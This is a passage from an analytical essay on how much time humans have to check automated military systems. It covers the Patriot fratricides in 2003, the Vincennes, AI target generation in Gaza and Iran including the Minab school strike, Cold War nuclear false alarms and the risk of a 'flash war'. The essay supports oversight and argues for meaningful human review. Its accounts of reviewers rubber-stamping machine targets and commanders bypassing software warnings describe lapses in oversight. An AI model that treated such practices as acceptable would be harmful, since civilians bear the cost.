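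But the battery at the front held its fire the next day without any extra time, because its officers no longer trusted the system. Its screen showed 15 missiles at once, it had lost contact with the command centre, and it had the authority to shoot. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. This account relies on unnamed sources, which are weak evidence, but if it is right, the crew's loss of trust helped as much as extra minutes had helped the other battery. It also supports Scharre's argument that people limited the damage in 2003, since a Patriot system that nobody could stop could have kept firing at friendly aircraft.

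The crew that shot down the Tornado also responded in time, within the minute they had, but their response was wrong. The lateness formula in the first section counts this under Pc, the chance of a wrong response, rather than Pt, the chance of a late one. The Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so they might well have fired just as soon if they'd had two minutes.

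That trust had some basis. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In fact, two of the US units' 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles over Iraq, operators had reason to check a warning that they could have trusted immediately during a mass missile attack.

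Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. By his account, an investigator told him after the war that his paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley says such research can predict the kinds of error people will make, but not when or how often. The Army's inquiry criticised training that drilled routines instead of developing critical thinking, according to his earlier article, *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

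The evidence suggests that classification rules, training and missing data had largely determined the outcome for the Tornado before it appeared, and the short window left little chance to correct these problems. Lack of time probably mattered more for the F/A-18, because the crews had only seconds to check the track. But the officer would have had longer if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, because the order to prepare would not then have fired a missile.

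### Four minutes on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might.

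The official investigation mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding puts more of the blame on the display, which showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for a rate-of-change indicator. Another explanation is that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane coming in to land, so crew members who asked about the old number got the Navy plane's data.

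The *Vincennes* crew had about four times as long to decide as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and their computer had the correct information, but they still made a fatal error. Extra time helps only if the crew can use it to find the fact that matters. The rate-of-change indicator that Jaffe wanted would have shown at a glance that the airliner was climbing.

### What changed afterwards

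After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. When Hawley wrote in 2017, Patriot units still needed the Air Force's permission for every shot.

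The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe, under which an operator must consent explicitly to each engagement. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control too, but accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. Hawley agrees that people could not keep up with a large salvo. Commanders therefore have to choose the mode in advance, based on the attack they expect. In 2003 the Army had prepared its crews for a mass attack, but friendly flights in the war outnumbered enemy missiles by over 4,000 to one.

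Britain's remedies gave crews more time to deal with an IFF failure. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that controllers test every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. A pilot could then learn of the failure early in the flight, rather than leaving a Patriot crew to guess in the last minute why the jet was not responding.

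CNA found similar benefits in ground operations in Afghanistan. From 2009, international forces studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation, and placed troops so they would be less likely to need heavy weapons. Soldiers then had fewer judgements to make under fire. The forces caused fewer civilian casualties with no apparent loss of effectiveness, but they changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single measure.

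Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reports that courses have hardly become longer, and that soldiers still move to other jobs before they become truly proficient. When tests depart from the script, crews still make the same kinds of mistakes.

Identification equipment also remains a weak point. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea. According to one account of the Navy's investigation, cited in Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets*, the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

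## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crews had to decide quickly because a missile seemed to be flying at them. An officer who approves bombing targets from a list usually has more time, because a strike on a building can usually wait. But software can cut the time for each target to seconds by proposing far more targets than people can check. Israeli intelligence officers say this happened in Gaza in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. The United States also relied on targeting software in its war with Iran. On the first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit a primary school and killed more than a hundred children.

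### How volume closes a window

If reviewers share the work equally, the time they have for each decision is

seconds per decision = reviewers × 3,600 ÷ recommendations per hour

Two reviewers who split 360 recommendations an hour have 20 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, they can do 12 an hour between them, and checking all 360 would take 60 people. An army can multiply its recommendations by 30 by installing a new program, but finding and training 58 more analysts takes longer.

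The number of mistakes can grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors when they have ten minutes but only a tenth when they have 20 seconds. At 12 recommendations an hour, 0.6 wrong targets get through each hour, compared with about 32 at 360 recommendations an hour. The catch rates are invented, but in this example 30 times as many recommendations lead to 54 times as many mistakes because reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors.

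### Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark people in Gaza for assassination. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to a copy in the AI Incident Database, all six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Guardian also reported their testimony, and most later coverage repeats it, so the many articles add little to the evidence.

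Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, as Fortune (2024) explains. Dawn reports that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why the program had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

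The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, who spent about that long on each target, mostly to make sure the person was male. In the Guardian's article, which Ednews reposted, the officer claims to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said a person had to verify the target for "just a few seconds". B. also mentioned checks that officers made at first. If they dropped those checks because the program usually seemed right, they showed the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review of the experiments.

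The army approved wide use of Lavender after its intelligence unit checked a random sample and concluded that the program was right 90% of the time, Ynetnews reports. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target was male could not have caught most of these errors, because it would reveal a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian mistaken for a fighter. More time would have helped little unless the officer also looked at different evidence.

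The formula doesn't fully explain the 20 seconds either. The officer handled "dozens" of targets a day, and 50 targets at 20 seconds each take 17 minutes. An officer with no other duties could have spent almost ten minutes on each in an eight-hour shift. A team of 30 could have given all 37,000 names ten minutes each in about 26 working days. If the testimony is accurate, the army had time for a much better check and did not require one. An officer quoted by Ynetnews said superiors were "always pressuring us" to provide more targets, which would explain why nobody wanted to slow down.

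Some of the decisions became urgent later. The Conversation describes another system in the +972 report, called Where's Daddy?, which tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. The alert opened a short window for the strike. An officer had already approved the person as a target by then, so someone had to notice any error in the approval before the bombing.

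### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets, that it follows the rules of proportionality and precaution, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described Lavender as "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources.

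Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that combines many sources and ranks the people in it could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about human review is more important, but the two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. A unit under pressure can skip an independent examination that the army's rules demand.

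RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, notes that nobody can fully verify the claims about these systems unless the IDF opens them to inspection. It still judges from the available evidence that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools Israel was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If that is right, a reviewer who trusted the output could not have made up for the bad data by taking more time over it.

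### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, a US military platform built by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. In March 2026 the Pentagon made it a "program of record", a long-term status meant to secure its funding, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one about every three and a half minutes over the month. Hudson puts US strikes alone at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them. The two totals are not directly comparable, because O'Connor counts targets rather than strikes and includes those hit by Israel.

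A rate of one strike every 86 seconds, or about 1,000 a day, doesn't show how long or how carefully anyone reviewed each target, because planners can prepare targets long before a war and many teams can work at once. If every target needed two hours of review, 84 reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up, and the US military could easily staff that. The military has not published the number of reviewers or the time they took.

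AI's exact part in choosing the targets is also unclear. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target or only that it displayed one someone else had chosen. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude, the best-known language model involved, does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, describes Claude as reportedly "used in target generation". The two accounts may differ little in practice if officers seldom reject a point of interest, but no published figures show how often they do.

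There is little evidence that such software makes strikes more accurate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. These figures are old, and image recognition has improved since. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the US introduced it. That is a reason to doubt claims that AI had made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rise, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change at the same time.

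### The school at Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported a higher death toll.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
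| --- | --- |
| 28 February | Missiles hit the school during US strikes on the naval base |
| 7 March | President Trump blames Iran; Defense Secretary Hegseth says the matter is under investigation |
| March | An independent military inquiry begins |
| April | US Central Command, which ran the campaign, receives the inquiry's findings |
| 19 May | Central Command's head says the attack "correlated" with US strikes |
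| 14 September | A UN fact-finding mission reports reasonable grounds to believe that the US committed a war crime |

The physical evidence for a US strike is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base that day, and fragments from the school are consistent with Tomahawk parts. Just Security notes that the US is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. But the US government had not formally accepted responsibility by the summer or published its inquiry by mid-September, so the account of what went wrong inside the military comes mostly from unnamed officials.

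Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In July, three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the sources thought this had directly contributed to the strike.

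The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought human error was probably the cause and new technology was unlikely to be. This was an early opinion, given before the independent inquiry had delivered its findings. It also separates technological causes from human error too sharply. If CNN's sources are right, the software did warn people, but those responsible for a very fast campaign did not act on the warning.

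The decision window at Minab was long. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years. Any analyst who checked the building against recent evidence in that time could have taken it off the list. The attackers also chose the day the war began. If 1,000 opening targets had each needed two hours of re-checking, 50 analysts could have done it in five eight-hour days. The commanders reportedly knew of the warnings and went ahead, whereas Knight Capital's staff did not read the 97 emails that might have saved the firm.

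The UN mission concluded that the US had aimed at the school building without properly verifying its use, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the naval base had hit the school by accident. It called the US's conduct "beyond mere negligence" and found it reckless. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people, five of them children, but the US denies carrying out that strike. The mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is lower than a criminal court would apply, and it had no access to the US military's records.

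### The case for speed

There are serious arguments for faster targeting. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, wrote *The Human–Machine Team* under a pseudonym. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, and proposes a machine that could process enough data to produce thousands of targets during a war. Without one, an army might run out of targets while its enemy could still fight.

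The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief extends its argument for automatic cyber defence to weapons, but more cautiously. The author argues that human review can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage" when the enemy doesn't use it, but accepts that lethal decisions raise questions nobody is ready to answer.

One officer who used Lavender trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier, because everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October. Anger and grief distort decisions, but a program that scores people without emotion can also make it easier to approve a killing, as the same officer said Lavender had.

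Faster analysis could give people more time to think, but only if they don't use the time saved to strike more targets. Suppose a mobile missile launcher will stay in the open for an hour. If analysts need 50 minutes to find and identify it, a commander has ten minutes left to consider who else might be nearby. If software does the analysis in five minutes, the commander has 55. But a commander who still takes only ten minutes and then moves on to the next target can order four strikes in that hour instead of one, with no more time to consider each.

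The limited evidence suggests that armies have used the time saved to strike more targets. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each name said that the method "saved a lot of time", while colleagues described constant demands for more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Nine months after the opening strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

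The launcher is also the strongest case for striking quickly, because it can drive away. A school or a naval base can't move, so a commander who treats every target as equally urgent gives up time to check the fixed ones for no military benefit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires testing and clear controls and displays, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. ARI, writing after the start of the Iran war, treats the directive as current policy.

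The directive sets no minimum time and does not define what counts as judgement. ARI points out that an operator could satisfy it by approving a recommendation after a glance, and argues that in some cases a system could comply with no human approval at all.

The policy also fits Maven awkwardly because it covers weapons that select and attack targets, while Maven gives information to people, who then order a strike with an ordinary missile. Formally, the person makes the whole decision. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued after Minab that nobody should base a targeting decision solely on an AI recommendation, but a signature can meet that standard if no one asks what the signer looked at.

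Many of the directive's critics prefer the term "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) cites a definition that requires people to be able to make informed choices in adequate time. Governments have not agreed on what the term means, and the US has criticised it as subjective.

The Cipher Brief piece argues that people reviewing an AI-generated target list can't go through all the data the system processed. They can notice a target that looks absurd, which is useful, but they can't confirm that the reasoning was sound. If so, much of the responsibility moves to the people who built the system, tested it and decided how far to rely on it. The piece says armies should slow the system or narrow its task until real review is possible, or else admit that it is effectively autonomous and design the safeguards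 accordingly.

### The five-second proposal

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. The rule would not cover systems that shoot down incoming projectiles, such as Trophy, which responds within milliseconds to protect vehicles from rockets. Commanders could also waive it when operations required. ARI calls five seconds a minimum and expects longer delays where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

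The number comes from three kinds of evidence, none of which fits the task well. The lower limit is based on studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds understood almost nothing of the situation, and most of the gain in understanding came by seven seconds. Deciding whether a building is a barracks is a different task from noticing a stopped lorry. Even drivers understood the situation best with much longer warnings in one experiment described in the first section.

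The upper limit comes from research on systems that help soldiers tell friend from enemy. When position updates arrived about ten seconds late, soldiers were much worse at identifying others. ARI infers that a ten-second wait is a real disadvantage. But those soldiers were working with old information, while a reviewer who waits ten seconds with an up-to-date screen is not, so the study provides little evidence about how long a review should last.

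ARI's last piece of evidence is the 2003 Tornado shootdown, though it concedes the case does not show that a five-second delay would have prevented the deaths. If the British board's longer estimate of the time the crew had is right, the case is even weaker support for such a short delay.

Better evidence would come from experiments in which military analysts review the same flawed targets with different amounts of time. ARI acknowledges that research on this subject is limited, which is why it turned to driving studies. It also says automation bias grows stronger as people have less time. That is plausible, since checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, but the driving studies measured how people regained control of a car, not whether soldiers in a hurry follow bad advice more often.

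Suppose a quick check of a target takes a median of one minute, with a σ of 0.5. By the lateness formula from the first section, fewer than one reviewer in a million would finish in five seconds, and only about one in 70 would finish in 20. Five seconds might be enough to cancel a mistaken click or notice that a marker is in the wrong country. A five-second delay would also prevent a system from firing the instant it recommends a target, which has some value as weapons get faster.

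The rule would have changed little in the cases above. The officer who used Lavender already took four times the proposed minimum. At Minab, the mistake was in the data, and people had years to find it. A delay per target also does nothing to limit volume. One reviewer could approve 720 targets an hour and still comply, or more if the delays could overlap.

The review-time formula suggests a more useful limit. If a proper check takes t seconds, a team should receive no more than

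reviewers × 3,600 ÷ t

recommendations an hour. For two reviewers and a ten-minute check, that is 12. The software could hold back the rest until someone was free, and commanders who wanted more targets would have to supply more reviewers. They could still choose too small a value for t, and reviewers could still approve a target after a glance. Inspectors could test for that by slipping known errors into the list and counting how many the reviewers caught.

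Hudson proposes a rule that works more like a trading halt. After grave harm to civilians, the military would have to pause, allow an independent audit and account for the strike in public. The pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent further harm if other targets on the list have the same fault. US and Israeli forces hit roughly 12,000 more targets in the month after Minab. Halting a whole campaign would be a lot to ask of a military at war. A narrower pause could cover only fixed targets with an unanswered warning about old intelligence. It would end for each target once an analyst had checked it.

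## Nuclear false alarms and the fear of a flash war

A commander can usually postpone a strike on a building, but a president who hears that missiles are on the way has about half an hour before they land, and only a few minutes to decide whether to fire back. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported several attacks that were not happening, and officers recognised each one as false before anyone launched a weapon. Some analysts now fear a "flash war", named after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated forces react to each other and fighting grows before leaders know it has begun.

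### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The US warning system used satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars, which track the missile itself. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado, combined the data and sent its analysis to other command posts. These included the Pentagon's command centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

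Officers dealt with false indications every day. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) count 3,703 routine conferences between command posts from January 1979 to June 1980, about seven a day. Officers held another 147 to discuss possible threats to North America. They escalated to a conference with senior commanders only four times, and had never held the highest-level conference, which brings in the president.

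One of the four began at 4 am on 3 October 1979, after a radar on the West Coast reported a missile launched from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. The duty officer at the Pentagon also considered calling Brzezinski and the defence secretary. But no second radar had confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. The West Coast radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

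Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated mass attack from a test appeared on NORAD's live displays. Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). In under a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw signs that did not fit a real attack. The satellites were working and showed no launches, and the radars detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed over 200. A conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the fault and that he did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it.

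Accounts differ on how far US forces reacted. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that nuclear bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Brown had the better information, though he was also defending his own department.

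The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the line. It had the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, reconstructs that night from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

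| Eastern time, 3 June 1980 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2:25 am | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 am | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 am | NORAD says its sensors have detected nothing |
| 2:31 am | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 am | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:49 am | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference with senior commanders |
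| 2:54 am | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 am | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had rejected the data within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen stayed clear because its data took another route, and NORAD could not see what it was sending out.

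On 6 June the chip produced the error again while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC started its engines a second time and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference ended.

Brzezinski received a call about one of these alarms, but it is unclear which. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, writes in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was a minute from calling Carter when Odom reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, but Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits November, so he may have merged the two alarms.

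### How well the safeguards worked

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the false data correctly. The GAO, which audits for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". Podvig is less impressed by the people involved than Hart and Goldwater were, because they could see from the sensors that no attack was under way, yet the duty officer was still bringing in more senior commanders 24 minutes after the first false number. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop doesn't guarantee much, because officers under pressure follow their checklists.

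SAC's first reaction is easier to defend than the long delay in ending the alarm. Bombers on the ground would have been lost in a real attack, and a crew can switch its engines off again. Even so, the Air Force changed the rule so that, under most conditions, SAC's duty officer would have to compare NORAD's message with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

The direct data was valuable because it did not pass through the faulty equipment. Suppose satellites and radars each falsely reported a mass attack once every 1,000 days, for ten minutes at a time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at the same moment about once in 200,000 years. But if one computer merges their data before anyone sees it, a single fault in that computer can make it look as if both detected an attack.

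Even independent sensors could have seemed to confirm a false alarm. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor whose work the National Security Archive summarises, points out that a real Soviet missile test might have coincided with one of the false alarms. Officers looking for confirmation would then have seen actual launches on the satellite display. Brown also worried about the opposite error. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

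### Stanislav Petrov in September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite appeared to detect a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. It classified the apparent launches as an attack, and an alert went automatically to the general staff. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, later said, "For 15 seconds, we were in a state of shock" (*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Peace Magazine, 2000).

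Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the satellite picture, which operators could also view, did not confirm the launches. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more than a few missiles, and that the new satellite system was not yet reliable. Within about five minutes he reported the alarm as false. Soviet radars could give leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, according to armscontrol.ru, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30.

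Podvig (2025) argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that Petrov's false alarm was extremely unlikely to lead to nuclear war, though many accounts credit him with preventing one. Several command centres stood between Petrov and any launch decision, and Soviet plans called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Before that, leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. This argument relies on the procedures, and no one knows how closely frightened leaders would have followed them. Still, even if Petrov had said nothing, an officer above him would probably have recognised the alarm as false.

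Podvig describes a Soviet incident that more closely resembles NORAD's 1979 accident. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. Data showing a simulated Chinese attack reached the general staff. The early-warning army's command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the first missile was due to land.

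### Launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The US version, called launch under attack, is meant to keep an attacker from destroying American land-based missiles in their silos.

A rough timeline shows how little time this leaves. Its detection time comes from Global Zero (2020), an anti-nuclear-weapons campaign group. The National Security Archive says early US radars gave about 15 minutes' warning. A 1975 RAND report, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that US missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision.

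| Minutes after a Russian launch | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 1 | Satellites detect the exhaust |
| About 15 | Radars detect the missiles |
| About 23 | Last moment for the president to decide |
| About 30 | Warheads land |

If officers wait for the radars to confirm the attack, what remains is

30 − 15 − 7 = 8 minutes

In those eight minutes they have to confer, reach the president and explain the options. If that takes five minutes, the president has three. Some of these figures are decades old, but the result is close to current estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, estimates two or three minutes at best for weighing the options. It adds that nobody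 can countermand the order after a false alarm.

Submarines can fire from much closer. In the 1960s, a radar network gave three to seven minutes' warning of launches off the American coast. If silo-based missiles need seven minutes to launch, even an instant decision would come too late or only just in time.

Missile speed explains only part of this. A country that can retaliate after an attack does not have to decide before the warheads land, and American missile submarines at sea would survive the loss of the silos. The Soviet Union considered launch on warning around 1970 and rejected it. According to Podvig, one Soviet document assumed that only 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that accepts the loss of launchers before it retaliates gives its leaders far longer to check whether a warning is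 real.

Russia has since moved towards launch on warning, at least on paper. Its 2020 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking, and in 2024 it extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedures have changed little. In its defence act for 2019, the US Congress requested a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The result was *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, by Chambers, Warden and colleagues.

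### The flash war argument

The officers of 1979 and 1980 had false data, but no enemy was reacting to what they did. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked at the Pentagon, worries about what happens when both sides automate their reactions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he asked whether there could be a war in which "interactions are so fast that they escalate" beyond people's control. Like Scharre, the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this risk to what happens in markets, and it extends the comparison to software that only advises commanders.

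The argument requires four things to be true at once. Both sides must let their systems act without waiting for approval, which Scharre expects because each has to go faster to keep up with the other. Each system must treat the other's reaction as a new trigger. Each action must provoke more than one response on average, or the exchange dies out, as a contained worm outbreak does. All this must happen before leaders can find out and stop it.

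Let r be the average number of actions that each action provokes. After n rounds, the latest round contains

rⁿ actions

Suppose r is 1.5 and each round takes ten seconds. One shot then leads to about 130 in the twelfth round, two minutes later. If people take ten minutes to approve each round, reaching that point takes two hours, which leaves time to telephone the other side. If r is 0.8, the exchange ends after about five shots in total, however fast the machines are. These values are invented, but they show that the rules for responding matter as well as the speed. An army that programs its drones to answer one shot with one shot is close to the threshold, while one that programs them to destroy whatever fired and everything near it is probably well above the threshold.

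People worried about such a loop long before AI. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and set off a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive, an official said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones, but would not promise that it couldn't happen. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, when American newspapers had already reported it, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger". Automated forces might respond to each other within seconds, and with an action instead of a message.

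### How far the comparison with markets holds

In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that regulators had installed circuit breakers in markets, but that battlefields have none. No authority can pause both armies. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did after the Flash Crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone. An army could switch off its own systems, but it would then be exposed while the enemy's kept firing, like a crypto exchange that halts trading while others stay open.

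In other ways a battlefield is less prone to such a collapse. A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, whereas weapons take time to arrive and eventually run out. Traders all see a price change almost at once, but armies often detect each other late or not at all. A trader profits from being a millisecond faster, while a general whose patrol has come under fire gains little from responding within a second, unless the patrol needs to shoot down further incoming fire.

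Armies could still copy one kind of safeguard from the markets without the enemy's agreement. The kind of limit that would have saved Knight Capital works inside a single firm. An army could likewise let a group of drones return fire ten times, for example, and then require an officer's permission to continue. This would stop one side's escalation after a known number of actions, and without fresh triggers the other side's systems might stop too. However, the drones might reach the limit during a real attack. The limit would also have to count the whole group's shots, since a hundred drones with ten shots each could do a great deal of damage.

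### Why faster software need not shorten the nuclear window

The main objection to the flash war argument is that missiles and communications set the pace of nuclear war. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, however fast the computers are. Software that analyses the warning sooner leaves more time for the decision. In the timeline above, if officers could confer and brief the president in one minute instead of five, the president would have seven minutes to decide instead of three.

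The arithmetic is sound, and it makes a purely nuclear flash war hard to imagine as long as a person has to order the launch. But the extra minutes help only if people can check the software's conclusion. In 1980 the officers could compare the processed numbers with the direct sensor data, and in 1983 Petrov could compare the computer's alert with a picture. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of random numbers. An AI's mistaken assessment might have been more convincing than those numbers, which looked wrong. Calling NORAD might not have helped if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

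Extra minutes make a false alarm safer only if leaders keep the same plan for responding to it, and governments could use the time to adopt a more dangerous policy. The Soviet Union rejected launch on warning partly because its radars detected missiles too late. With faster and better warning, it might have chosen differently, and the 1983 alarm would then have been much more dangerous.

### Cyber operations and drones at close range

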